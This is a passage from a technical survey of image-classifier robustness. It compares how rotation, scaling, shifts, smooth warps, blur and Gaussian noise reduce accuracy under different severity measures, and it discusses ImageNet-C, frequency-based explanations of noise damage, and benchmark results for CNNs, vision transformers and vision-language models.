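The ranking of the distortions changes with the displacement. Rotation and shrinking reduce accuracy equally at 16 pixels, but shrinking reduces it far more at 40. At 70 pixels, shifting becomes slightly more damaging than enlarging, although the enlarging figure is extrapolated slightly beyond 1.75, the largest factor tested. The enormous loss from shrinking in the last row comes mainly from lost detail rather than movement, since at a factor of 0.23 the whole photograph fills only about 5 per cent of the frame.

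The order at 40 pixels also depends a little on the model. ResNet-152 has the same order as ResNet-50, losing 9.2 points to shrinking, 5.1 to rotation, 3.6 to enlarging and 2.2 to shifting. ViT-B/16 loses 12.4 points to shrinking and 7.4 to rotation, but its losses from enlarging and shifting are nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.5 points.

The direction in which displacement is measured is a less obvious choice, but it affects the ranking more. The calculation above measures from each point in the original image to its new position, whereas the displacement field v(p) runs from each pixel of the new image to its source in the original. The two distances are equal for rotations and shifts but differ for scaling, where the distance measured from the new image is |1/s − 1|r. Measured that way, a displacement of 40 pixels corresponds to shrinking to 0.70, which lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.1 points,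 or enlarging to 1.76, which lowers it by about 8. Shrinking and enlarging therefore swap places in the ranking, with rotation now between them. Both conventions are legitimate, so matching distortions by displacement doesn't establish whether rotation or scaling is worse.

The comparison also depends on averaging pixel movement over the frame. If severity is instead the movement of the pixel that moves farthest, large shifts are steeper than large rotations. A 25-degree rotation moves the corners by 69 pixels and lowers accuracy by 6.7 points, while a shift of 69 pixels lowers it by 8.8. A 45-degree rotation moves the corners by 121 pixels, which is over half the frame, and lowers accuracy by 15.1 points, while a shift of only half the frame lowers it by 28.

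The root-mean-square figure is probably the more useful comparison, but it overstates how far rotation moves the object, because ImageNet objects tend to sit near the middle, where a rotation moves pixels least. Over the central square of 112 by 112 pixels, a 25-degree turn produces a root-mean-square displacement of 20 pixels, half that of the matching shift. Rotation still lowers accuracy more than the shift does, which suggests that the change of orientation matters as well as the distance moved.

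One could also measure distances against the size of the objects instead of the frame. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, similarly expresses blur and loss of resolution relative to the typical spacing between heads in each photograph. Ten pixels of motion blur can merge two distant faces but barely affect a close one.

### Euclidean distance between images

Euclidean distance can measure the strength of both noise and geometric distortion, whereas displacement can't measure noise because noise doesn't move anything in the image. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the pixel values of the original and distorted images. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 values, so noise with standard deviation σ changes it by a distance of about 388σ before clipping. Dividing the distance by 388 gives the root-mean-square difference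 per value, which is σ for noise. For a geometric distortion, the result is its equivalent noise level.

By a rough calculation, accuracy falls much more steeply under noise than under a shift of equal Euclidean distance. If brightness in a photograph has standard deviation s and pixels a certain distance apart have correlation ρ, shifting the picture by that distance produces a root-mean-square difference of s√(2(1 − ρ)), ignoring the filler at the edge. With s = 0.23 and a high correlation of 0.9 between pixels 16 apart, the difference is 0.10. Noise of that level lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.9 points, while the 16-pixel shift lowers it by 0.7. If the correlation is 0.7, the matching noise level is 0.18, which lowers accuracy by about 20 points. The exact values vary between photographs.

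Euclidean distance exaggerates small movements. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The distance between the two images is then the largest possible, yet nobody would see a difference except at the border.

### Petrini and colleagues on smooth warps and noise

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, used Euclidean distance to compare noise with warps. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation that can be smoothly undone, so it stretches a picture without tearing or folding it. They generate such deformations at random. With u and v as horizontal and vertical position, each running from 0 to 1 across the image, the horizontal displacement is

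τ(u, v) = Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

and the vertical displacement has the same form with its own coefficients. Each Cᵢⱼ is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), so fast waves are weaker than slow ones. The parameter T sets the overall strength, and a cutoff c removes every wave with i² + j² > c². At c = 3, four waves remain in each direction. That makes eight coefficients, as many as in the DCT warps of Alfarra and colleagues, but the waves here are zero along the edges of the frame. The border therefore stays put, so no filler enters and no content leaves.

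For each network f, where f(x) is its output for image x, they then compute

R_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

Here τx is the warped image and η is random noise whose length equals the average Euclidean distance between the warped images and their originals. The angle brackets stand for the median over test images and random draws. A value of 1 means that a warp and equally large noise change the output equally. Because the ratio compares squared changes, a value of 0.01 means that the warp changes the output a tenth as much as the noise does.

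The warp strength is set so that pixels near the centre move by about one pixel, because much weaker warps would mostly test the interpolation method and much stronger ones would tear the image.

Before training, R_f was close to 1 for modern networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1, meaning that warps changed the output about three to ten times less than noise did. The networks therefore learn this relative tolerance. It appeared after roughly a thousand training images and increased with more. It depended only mildly on whether training included shifts, crops and flips. Simpler networks did not learn it. In a fully connected network, where every unit receives input from every pixel, R_f rose above 1 during training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, it reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10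 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error on ordinary images followed

error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

An R_f of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6 per cent and an R_f of 0.01 to 2 per cent. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and the error was 0.97. Depth and other design features predicted R_f much less well.

Petrini and colleagues measured networks' sensitivity to warps and to noise separately, each relative to the typical difference between the outputs for two unrelated test images. More training data always made networks more sensitive to noise, but it raised sensitivity to warps in some cases and lowered it in others. The ratio of warp sensitivity to noise sensitivity, R_f, predicted test error much better than either quantity alone. A low R_f can therefore result from higher sensitivity to noise as well as from lower sensitivity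 to warps. The researchers' explanation is that an accurate classifier has to change its output sharply at the boundary between two classes, which makes it more sensitive to random changes in general, but it also learns that smooth deformation seldom takes an image across such a boundary.

R_f measures how far the output moves, not how many answers become wrong. The scores can change a lot without changing the top class, while a slight change can reverse a close decision. A movement of one pixel is also far smaller than the 16 to 70 pixels compared above. The ratio still shows that trained networks react more to noise than to mild smooth warps of the same Euclidean size. The shift calculation, which measures points of accuracy at larger movements, also suggests that noise has the greater effect.

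### Image-similarity scores

The formulas engineers use to measure how badly compression or transmission damages a picture can also be used to measure the severity of other distortions. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. On a 0 to 1 brightness scale, it equals −20 log₁₀ of the root-mean-square difference between the original and distorted images, so a difference of 0.1 gives 20 decibels. PSNR is Euclidean distance converted to a different scale, with higher values for smaller changes. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical images.

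*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores on 500 ImageNet photographs for ten corruptions at five levels each. It also reports the accuracy of three classifiers that first score an image for a set of visual concepts and then choose a class from those scores. All three use the same CLIP vision transformer. Together, the two sets of results show how accuracy varies when PSNR is nearly constant. The figures below are for a classifier with 69.8 per cent accuracy on clean images.

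| Distortion | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, level 5 | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14% |
| Gaussian noise, level 3 | 18.4 | 0.34 | 30% |
| Dead pixels at random places, level 3 | 17.8 | 0.49 | 35% |
| Dead pixels in a regular grid, level 3 | 18.3 | 0.49 | 55% |

Motion blur reduces accuracy much more than noise at the same distance from the original image, and a regular grid of dead pixels reduces it far less. SSIM is no better as a measure of difficulty, since images with scores of 0.47 to 0.49 produce accuracies between 14 and 55 per cent. Fog at its mildest level has a PSNR of 14.4, worse than anything in the table, but leaves accuracy at 56 per cent, whereas noise at that PSNR would leave about 9 per cent. Fog mostly brightens the picture and lowers its contrast, which changes many pixel values but preserves the outlines.

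Noise therefore does more damage than some changes of equal Euclidean size, but it is not the worst distortion by that measure. The ten corruptions include no rotations or warps, so the comparison cannot rank geometric distortions.

Similarity scores have a more basic problem with those families. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a more elaborate score, visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They define severity as 1 − VIF, with negative values set to 0, so it runs from 0 for an undamaged image to 1 when nothing usable remains. They apply it to 14 kinds of noise, blur and colour change, and state that it does not suit geometric distortion. This is probably because, as the stripes illustrate, these scores compare the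 two images place by place, so a picture that has moved scores badly even when every object in it is intact.

### Difficulty for people

Human performance is a more natural measure of strength because it does not require the original and distorted images to line up. If people recognise as many objects in pictures rotated by a certain angle as in pictures with a certain amount of noise, the two distortions are equally difficult for them, however much each changes the pixels.

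Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, built such a scale from existing experiments in which people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The data cover 65 combinations of distortion and strength. For each combination they convert every participant's accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and calculate

Δ = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / (standard deviation for undistorted images).

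Suppose people typically score 95 per cent on ordinary pictures and 80 per cent on distorted ones, and that the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.5. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39, and Δ is −3.1. Any other distortion with Δ = −3.1 counts as equally severe.

Xu and colleagues also compared the kinds of mistakes people made. Mistakes were more alike between conditions of similar difficulty than between conditions with the same type of distortion, which is some evidence that the scale captures more than the percentage of correct answers. The scale also identifies settings that are too strong to be informative. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not score significantly above chance.

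But each condition had only four participants, so individual values of Δ are rough. Human accuracy also depends on how the experiment is set up. Shen and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and longer viewing might well help more with some distortions than with others.

The human scale also measures something slightly different, which is how much more a distortion hurts a classifier than it hurts people. That was a natural way to look for weaknesses when people were far ahead. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic distortions chosen to be unlike models' training images, found that the best models now match or exceed people on many of them. At a strength where people can only guess, an image may still contain information that a model can use. No one appears to have placed all six families on a human scale at graded strengths, so the scale cannot yet rank them.

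Some benchmarks use a reference classifier in place of people, and divide a model's errors under each corruption by the reference classifier's errors under the same corruption. Xu and colleagues object that the scale then depends on that classifier's peculiarities. If it is weak against noise, noise will look easy for every model measured against it.

### Equal severity levels are not equal difficulty

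Many benchmarks don't put distortion strengths on a common scale. They give each distortion a few numbered or named levels, so readers may compare, for example, "high" noise with "high" rotation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) has the largest recent set of such results. It tested 11 vision-language models, which take an image with a question and reply in words, on 49 distortions. Of these, 42 have low, mid and high levels and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The models come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, and the main results are averages over nine of the 11 models. The questions are multiple choice, with 869 from MMBench, which relies heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning.

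The largest losses came from distortions that resample or bend the picture. On MMBench, the high level of "upsample", which enlarges by interpolation, lowered the nine models' scores by 26 to 34 points. A strong elastic warp, which displaces pixels smoothly at random, lowered them by 23 to 29. Low-level glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, reduced scores by 8.1 points on average, whereas strong JPEG compression reduced those of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one. Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and that mild spatial distortions often do more harm than severe changes to colour or brightness.

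The settings behind the "low" and "high" labels weaken this as a ranking of distortion families. "High" Gaussian noise is only σ = 0.10, a level at which ResNet-50 still classifies 68 per cent of images correctly. "High" rotation is 30 degrees, and rotation is not among the five most damaging distortions for any of the nine models on MMBench, at any level. Qwen3-VL-30B's fifth-largest loss at the high level is 5.7 points, so it loses at most that much from a 30-degree rotation. The Qwen and InternVL models lose only 0.8 points under the low-level elastic warp. Most of the evidence for fragility under mild spatial distortions therefore comes from glass blur.

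The upsampling result is also hard to interpret, because the published parameters give only a scale factor, which is six at the high level. If the software also crops the enlarged image back to its original frame, only 1/36 of the picture remains, and the missing content would explain the accuracy loss better than interpolation.

Even within a single distortion, a higher level did not always cause a larger loss. Under glass blur, the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at mid and 4.1 at high, perhaps because stronger blurring smooths over the scrambled pixels. Losses did not rise steadily with level in 30 per cent of model-distortion combinations on MMBench and 56 per cent on MMMU-Pro. Those percentages probably overstate the problem, because any reversal counts, however small. Most low-level losses were under one point, and on MMMU-Pro one point is about five questions.

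Two other benchmarks from 2026 warn against comparing different distortions by severity level. *CrowdCC* states that its light, moderate and high levels rank intensity within a corruption and do not equate perceptual strength or counting difficulty between corruptions. Zhang and colleagues say much the same of their five levels, even though they calibrated six of their ten corruptions with PSNR and SSIM before testing any model. At level 5, the classifier in the table above scores 5 per cent under Gaussian noise and 47 per cent when a large patch of the picture is missing.

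Outside plain classification, geometric distortions can also change the right answer. Mirroring an image left to right lowered the vision-language models' scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, compared with 0.2 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Mirroring doesn't change whether an image shows a cat, but it does change which object is on the left, and it reverses any writing. *CrowdCC* adjusts its annotations when a corruption changes the number of people who should be counted. Without such a correction, some of the measured loss comes from outdated reference answers rather than model errors.

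### Which rankings survive a change of yardstick

Comparisons between models under a single type of distortion are least affected by how strength is measured. Changing the horizontal axis of a noise plot from σ to decibels or VIF moves every model's curve in the same way, so ViT-B/16 stays ahead of ResNet-50 at each noise level that Maheshwari tested.

Averages over several levels are less reliable, because the weight given to mild and strong distortions depends on how strength is measured. Shen and colleagues found that almost all the Gaussian noise images in ImageNet-C fall in the more severe half of their VIF scale. When they covered the whole scale evenly, two ResNet-50 models trained on images with altered textures swapped places in the ranking.

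At equal root-mean-square displacement, shifting lowers ResNet-50's accuracy less than rotation or shrinking does. This result is fairly stable. It holds at all three distances and under both ways of measuring displacement, but not if severity means the farthest movement of any pixel. The order of rotation, shrinking and enlarging changes with the distance and with the image from which displacement is measured.

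At equal Euclidean distance, noise is steeper than shifts and mild smooth warps, according to both the accuracy arithmetic and R_f. Euclidean distance is the only measure here that has put noise and geometric distortion on one scale, but it can be large for movement that a person would hardly notice. The claim that noise is the steepest distortion therefore depends on using Euclidean distance, and even by that measure motion blur is steeper.

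## Why does noise do so much damage, and does its frequency matter?

At equal Euclidean distance, noise lowers accuracy more than shifts and mild warps do. Noise spreads evenly over all the frequencies in an image, while a photograph's content is mostly at low frequencies, so increasing noise obscures fine detail long before it obscures outlines. How much accuracy drops depends on how a network uses fine detail.

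### ImageNet-C and its noise levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severity levels each. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. For Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light, the levels are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on a 0 to 1 brightness scale. The benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they were not trained on, so under its rules researchers should not train on it.

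The benchmark's score adds up a model's error rates over the five levels and divides by the sum for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

ResNet-50's average error under Gaussian noise was 80 per cent of AlexNet's. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the work, gives AlexNet's average error under this noise as 88.6 per cent. ResNet-50's average error was therefore about 71 per cent, which means its accuracy fell from 76.1 per cent on clean images to about 29 per cent.

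Other experiments with the same noise levels give higher figures. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports 44.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy, and interpolating Maheshwari's results at the five levels gives about 52 per cent. JPEG compression probably explains much of the gap between Yin's figure and Hendrycks and Dietterich's, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their noisy images as lightly compressed JPEGs, whereas Yin and colleagues added the noise in memory without compressing the images afterwards. Maheshwari's figure may be higher still because the software added the same noise to all three colours, or added it before shrinking the photographs, which would have averaged some of it away. A noise result for "ImageNet-C" is therefore hard to compare with one from a home-made test,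 even when σ is the same.

The nominal σ also overstates how much the strongest noise changes an image. At σ = 0.38, the Euclidean distance for a 224-pixel colour image should be 388σ, or 147, but *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) measured an average of only 99.3 on the level-5 images, equivalent to σ = 0.26. Clipping pixel values to the valid range accounts for most of the difference. At σ = 0.38, it reduces the root-mean-square change to 0.32 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.27 for a black one.

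Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had improved almost no more than clean accuracy from AlexNet to ResNet. Measured in percentage points, this is right for Gaussian noise, since AlexNet lost 45 and ResNet-50 lost 47. But AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5 per cent, so it lost 80 per cent of its accuracy, while ResNet-50 lost 62 per cent. Robustness therefore improved between 2012 and 2015 if it is measured by the share of accuracy lost, but not if it is measured in points.

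### Noise is flat and photographs are not

Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels is equivalent to adding equally strong Gaussian noise to every DCT coefficient, so before clipping, noise of σ = 0.1 changes the slowest and fastest waves equally.

Photographs, by contrast, hold most of their energy in a few low-frequency waves. The many high-frequency coefficients are small and encode sharp changes and fine detail, as *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) explains.

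A standard approximation is that the average squared coefficient is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. The typical coefficient then has size c/r, where r = √(j₁² + j₂²) combines the horizontal and vertical wave numbers. For one colour of a 224-pixel image whose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.23, the squared coefficients, excluding the constant one, must add up to 224² × 0.23², or 2,654, so c is about 15.6. The image is stronger than the noise where 15.6/r exceeds σ, which is where r is below 15.6/σ.

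The table applies this to the ImageNet-C levels, ignoring clipping. The third column gives the share of waves in which the image is stronger than the noise, and the fourth gives the share of the image's energy in those waves. The accuracies are interpolations from Maheshwari's ResNet-50 results.

| σ | Image stronger up to r = | Share of waves | Share of image energy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
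| 0.08 | 195 | 60% | 96% | 70% |
| 0.12 | 130 | 26% | 91% | 65% |
| 0.18 | 87 | 12% | 85% | 56% |
| 0.26 | 60 | 6% | 79% | 43% |
| 0.38 | 41 | 3% | 74% | 25% |

At σ = 0.18, noise is stronger than the image in almost nine tenths of the waves, including all those that repeat in less than about five pixels. The remaining waves hold 85 per cent of the image's energy, so the picture still looks like an ordinary photograph with heavy grain, but ResNet-50 has already lost 20 points of accuracy.

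The same σ is more severe on a small image. For a 32-pixel image with the same brightness spread, the constant c is 2.6, so at σ = 0.1 the image dominates the noise only up to r = 26, compared with 156 for the larger image. *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, which has 32-pixel images in 100 classes, and AlexNet on ImageNet. Noise of σ = 0.04 cut the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy by 32 points, from 70.3 to 38.6 per cent, and AlexNet's by five points. The networks differ as well as the images, but the effect of a given σ on CIFAR-100 can't be assumed to hold on ImageNet.

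### Missing detail or false detail?

Noise could lower accuracy by hiding fine detail that the network needs or by adding false detail that misleads the network. An experiment by Yin and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They put a low-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50. The filter removed all but a 45 by 45 square of the lowest-frequency waves, about 4 per cent of the total. This network scored 70.8 per cent on clean images, only 5.4 points below the ordinary one. A network can evidently classify photographs without their fine detail and lose little accuracy, so hidden detail can't explain most of the 31 points that the ordinary network loses to noise.

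False detail probably explains a good part of the rest. The filter also removes about 96 per cent of the noise energy, and the filtered network lost 22 points under noise instead of 31. It still lost accuracy because the filter lets low frequencies through, and they contain noise too. Near the edge of that band, the typical image coefficient is about 0.35, no larger than the strongest noise.

Convolutional filters that detect edges can turn noise into false detail. Averaging nine pixels reduces independent noise from σ to σ/3, but subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, as a simple edge detector does, increases it to 1.4σ. In a photograph where neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.98, their brightness typically differs by about 0.05. Noise of σ = 0.1 adds a random difference of 0.14, nearly three times as large, at every position, so the edge detector responds even in smooth areas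 such as sky and walls.

ResNet-50 makes this worse with max pooling, an early step that keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. If the true values are all zero, the largest of nine independent noise values averages about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so noise raises the output instead of cancelling out. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, trained versions of ResNet-50 with average pooling instead of max pooling. Test accuracy under noise rose from 27.3 to 43.1 per cent on photographs of aircraft models, but only from 26.1 to 26.8 per cent on bird species, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

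### What 1,174 models show about design

Kim and colleagues also ran a Gaussian noise test on 1,174 pretrained models from timm, a public library of image classifiers. The models below are vision transformers trained with the same recipe, first on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and then on the standard 1,000-class version. Each entry lists accuracy on clean images, then under noise, in per cent.

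| Transformer | 224-pixel input | Loss | 384-pixel input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 75.5 → 40.3 | 35.1 | 78.4 → 30.5 | 47.9 |
| Small, 16-pixel patches | 81.4 → 62.4 | 19.0 | 83.8 → 62.3 | 21.6 |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 84.5 → 71.2 | 13.3 | 86.0 → 70.9 | 15.1 |
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 85.8 → 76.6 | 9.2 | 87.1 → 76.2 | 10.9 |
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 80.7 → 65.3 | 15.4 | 83.4 → 63.7 | 19.6 |

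Model size matters most here. The tiny model loses almost four times as many points as the large one. Input resolution has a smaller but consistent effect. In every row, the 384-pixel version starts out more accurate than the 224-pixel version and ends up less accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since reducing an image from 384 to 224 pixels with proper smoothing blends neighbouring pixels and leaves about a third of the noise energy per pixel.

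They make a similar argument for patch size. For filters that pass mainly low frequencies, they prove that the noise energy in each output falls at least as fast as 1/k², where k is the filter's width, so doubling the patch from 16 to 32 pixels should cut it to a quarter. They report that models with larger patches resist noise better, but they measure resistance by how far a model climbs in the ranking of all 1,174 models, and a model that starts near the bottom has more room to climb. The base model with 32-pixel patches actually loses more points of accuracy than the one with 16-pixel patches, and a version with 8-pixel patches loses the least, at 12.3 points. The theorem may well hold for a single layer, but these results don't show that larger patches protect the whole network.

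Kim and colleagues also offer preprocessing as an explanation. Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a fixed mean from each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. CLIP models divide by smaller numbers than many other transformers do, which magnifies every change in brightness up to 1.91 times as much. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenAI CLIP model on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about 100 categories, using the larger numbers instead raised test accuracy under noise from 76.9 to 86.9 per cent. But division scales the image and the noise equally, so it can't improve the ratio between them. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 91.7 to 95.4 per cent, so part of the benefit may be that fine-tuning went better.

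### Adding one wave at a time

Gaussian noise disturbs all frequencies together, so it can't reveal which ones do the damage. Yin and colleagues tested them separately, using the discrete Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT whose waves repeat across the edges of the image. For each frequency (i, j) they built a pattern U containing only that wave, scaled it to length one, and added it to the test images:

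X′ = X + r v U,

where v is the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random. Measuring the error rate for every wave and plotting it at position (i, j) gives a Fourier heat map, a picture of where a model is weak.

On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and 1,000 test images, an ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 gave the same result on the full ImageNet validation set with v = 15.7. But the ImageNet map covers only the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies, or up to 31 cycles across the image. The highest of these repeats about every seven pixels along a row, so the map shows that the network is weak at middle frequencies but leaves out the highest ones.

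A single wave can do far more harm than Gaussian noise of the same size. With a norm of v = 24, certain waves pushed ImageNet accuracy below 10 per cent, although a person could still recognise the pictures. If that norm applies to each colour channel separately, the root-mean-square change is 24/224, or 0.107. If it covers all the channels together, the change is smaller. In Maheshwari's test, ResNet-50 is still about 67 per cent accurate under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.107. However, this compares the most harmful waves on the map with average Gaussian noise.

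The first layer of ResNet-50, whose filters are 7 by 7 pixels, suggests why concentration matters. If a single-colour filter's 49 weights trace out a wave and their squares add up to one, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the filter's output fluctuate with the same standard deviation. A wave that matches the filter and has the same root-mean-square strength as the noise makes the output fluctuate √(49/2), or about five, times as much, because all 49 contributions reinforce one another. The wave also covers the whole frame, so the filter responds to the same false texture everywhere.

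Very slow waves are an exception. A filter whose weights add up to zero, such as an edge detector, does not respond to a uniform change in brightness and barely responds to a gradual one. This is consistent with the safe region at the centre of the heat maps.

### Low, middle and high bands of the DCT

No published study appears to have changed the low, middle and high DCT coefficients of pixel values by equal amounts and reported the accuracy for each band, but the Fourier results are a reasonable substitute. A DCT wave with index j completes j/2 cycles across the image, so the ImageNet heat map covers DCT indices up to about 62 in each direction. A perturbation confined to the first few indices should do little harm to an ordinary ResNet-50, while one of the same size between roughly 10 and 60 should do much more.

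The closest DCT work, *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removes coefficients during training instead of disturbing them during testing. It trains VGG16, an older convolutional network, on images after deleting every coefficient smaller than a random threshold between 0 and 50. Most of the deleted coefficients are high-frequency. If brightness was measured from 0 to 255, a threshold of 50 equals about 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale, so it deletes roughly the coefficients that noise of σ = 0.2 would swamp.

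Although this network never saw noise in training, it averaged 53.0 per cent on ImageNet across five strong noise levels, against 32.5 for the ordinary VGG16. (These look like top-5 figures, since VGG16 scores 92.6 on clean images.) Its score on clean images was about five points lower than VGG16's. A network that has learned not to rely on weak, high-frequency waves is less easily misled when noise alters them, which supports the explanation that noise does its damage by adding false detail.

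Several recent experiments add noise limited to particular frequency bands. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests two classifiers on ImageNet with noise centred on one frequency at a time. One was trained partly on event-camera data, which records changes in brightness and so emphasises edges. That model loses less accuracy than the other under high-frequency noise, but the two lose similar amounts in the lower half of the frequency range. The paper's explanation is that the edge-based model relies on low and middle frequencies to find edges.

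*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method from the study of human eyesight to measure how sensitive a model is to faint patterns at each frequency. It then adds band-limited noise with the same root-mean-square size in every band. For two InternVL3 vision-language models, noise did the most damage at the frequencies where sensitivity peaked. The most harmful band can therefore differ between models and need not be the highest.

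Vision transformers may rely more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do. *Beyond Compression* (2026) recounts an earlier argument that attention acts as a low-pass filter, weakening high-frequency components a little more with each layer. Attention mixes patches by weighted averaging, which suppresses rapid variation. This would help explain why ViT-B/16 stays accurate under more noise than ResNet-50, though differences in training could too.

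Transformers still have trouble with high frequencies. *Later Is Better* (2026), which drops or merges patches so that transformers need less computation, reports accuracy under two coloured noises at the highest level of a follow-up benchmark to ImageNet-C. Blue noise has most of its energy at high frequencies and brownish noise at low ones. With the same amount of patch reduction in every layer, DeiT-S, a small transformer, scored 50.4 per cent under blue noise and 66.4 under brownish noise, while a ViT-S of similar size scored 53.1 and 60.4. Both models did worse under blue noise, which agrees with the heat maps, but nothing indicates that the benchmark gave the two noises equal strength, so the size of the gap means little.

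### Training moves the weak band

The frequencies at which a network is weak depend on how it was trained. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially, on images altered to cause errors. Both methods greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. In a separate test, they added noise of fixed magnitude within a narrow low-frequency band, and the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network made the most errors.

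The same trade-off appears on ImageNet-C. The table shows the accuracy (%) of ResNet-50 trained with and without Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.4, averaged over the five severity levels of each corruption.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Low contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 |

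Gaussian noise and glass blur mostly affect detail that is finer than a photograph's main content. Fog and loss of contrast mostly change low frequencies, which are the gradual variations across an image. A network that has learned to rely less on fine detail depends more on these low frequencies, so fog reduces its accuracy more.

Changing the order in which a network is trained on different frequencies also changes which frequencies it handles worst. *FastDINOv2* (2025) trains a DINOv2-style transformer on coarse versions of the images first and adds fine detail later. Its heat map shows far fewer errors than the ordinary version's at low to middle frequencies, but more in part of the range above them.

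Frequency doesn't fully explain how a distortion affects accuracy, even when the distortion only alters brightness. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average spectrum as fog and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became more tolerant of individual low-frequency waves but worse at classifying foggy images. At the highest fog level it scored 46 per cent, compared with 74 for the ordinary network. Two distortions can have the same energy at every frequency and look different, because the spectrum leaves out how the waves line up.

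The same limit applies to geometric distortion. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) describes each distortion by the spectrum of the difference between the altered and original images, averaged over many pictures. If a picture shifts by t pixels, each wave's amplitude in the difference is its original amplitude times 2|sin(πft)|, where f is its frequency in cycles per pixel along the direction of the shift. A one-pixel shift therefore changes fast waves much more than slow ones, relative to their original amplitudes. Yet small shifts barely lower ResNet-50's accuracy, because they move the fine detail without replacing it with anything false.

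### People and networks under rising noise

People cope with noise better than the convolutional networks of the 2010s did. In 2017 Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam compared the two under Gaussian noise and blur. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, people did better even when the networks had been trained on the same distortion. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made similar comparisons in 2017 and 2018. They found that training a network on one corruption did not help with others, and that people and networks made different mistakes. Rusak, citing two such studies, says network accuracy falls much faster than human accuracy as the distortion grows.

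Newer networks tolerate much more noise than AlexNet. In Borkar and Karam's results, AlexNet's accuracy drops from 56.9 per cent on clean images to 37.4 at σ = 0.08, 12.6 at σ = 0.16 and 0.9 at σ = 0.39. It loses half its accuracy at about σ = 0.11. In Maheshwari's results, ResNet-50 loses half at about 0.29, and ViT-L/16 keeps slightly more than half at 0.5. The experiments may have applied the noise differently, but a more than 2.5-fold difference in tolerable σ is too large to dismiss for that reason.

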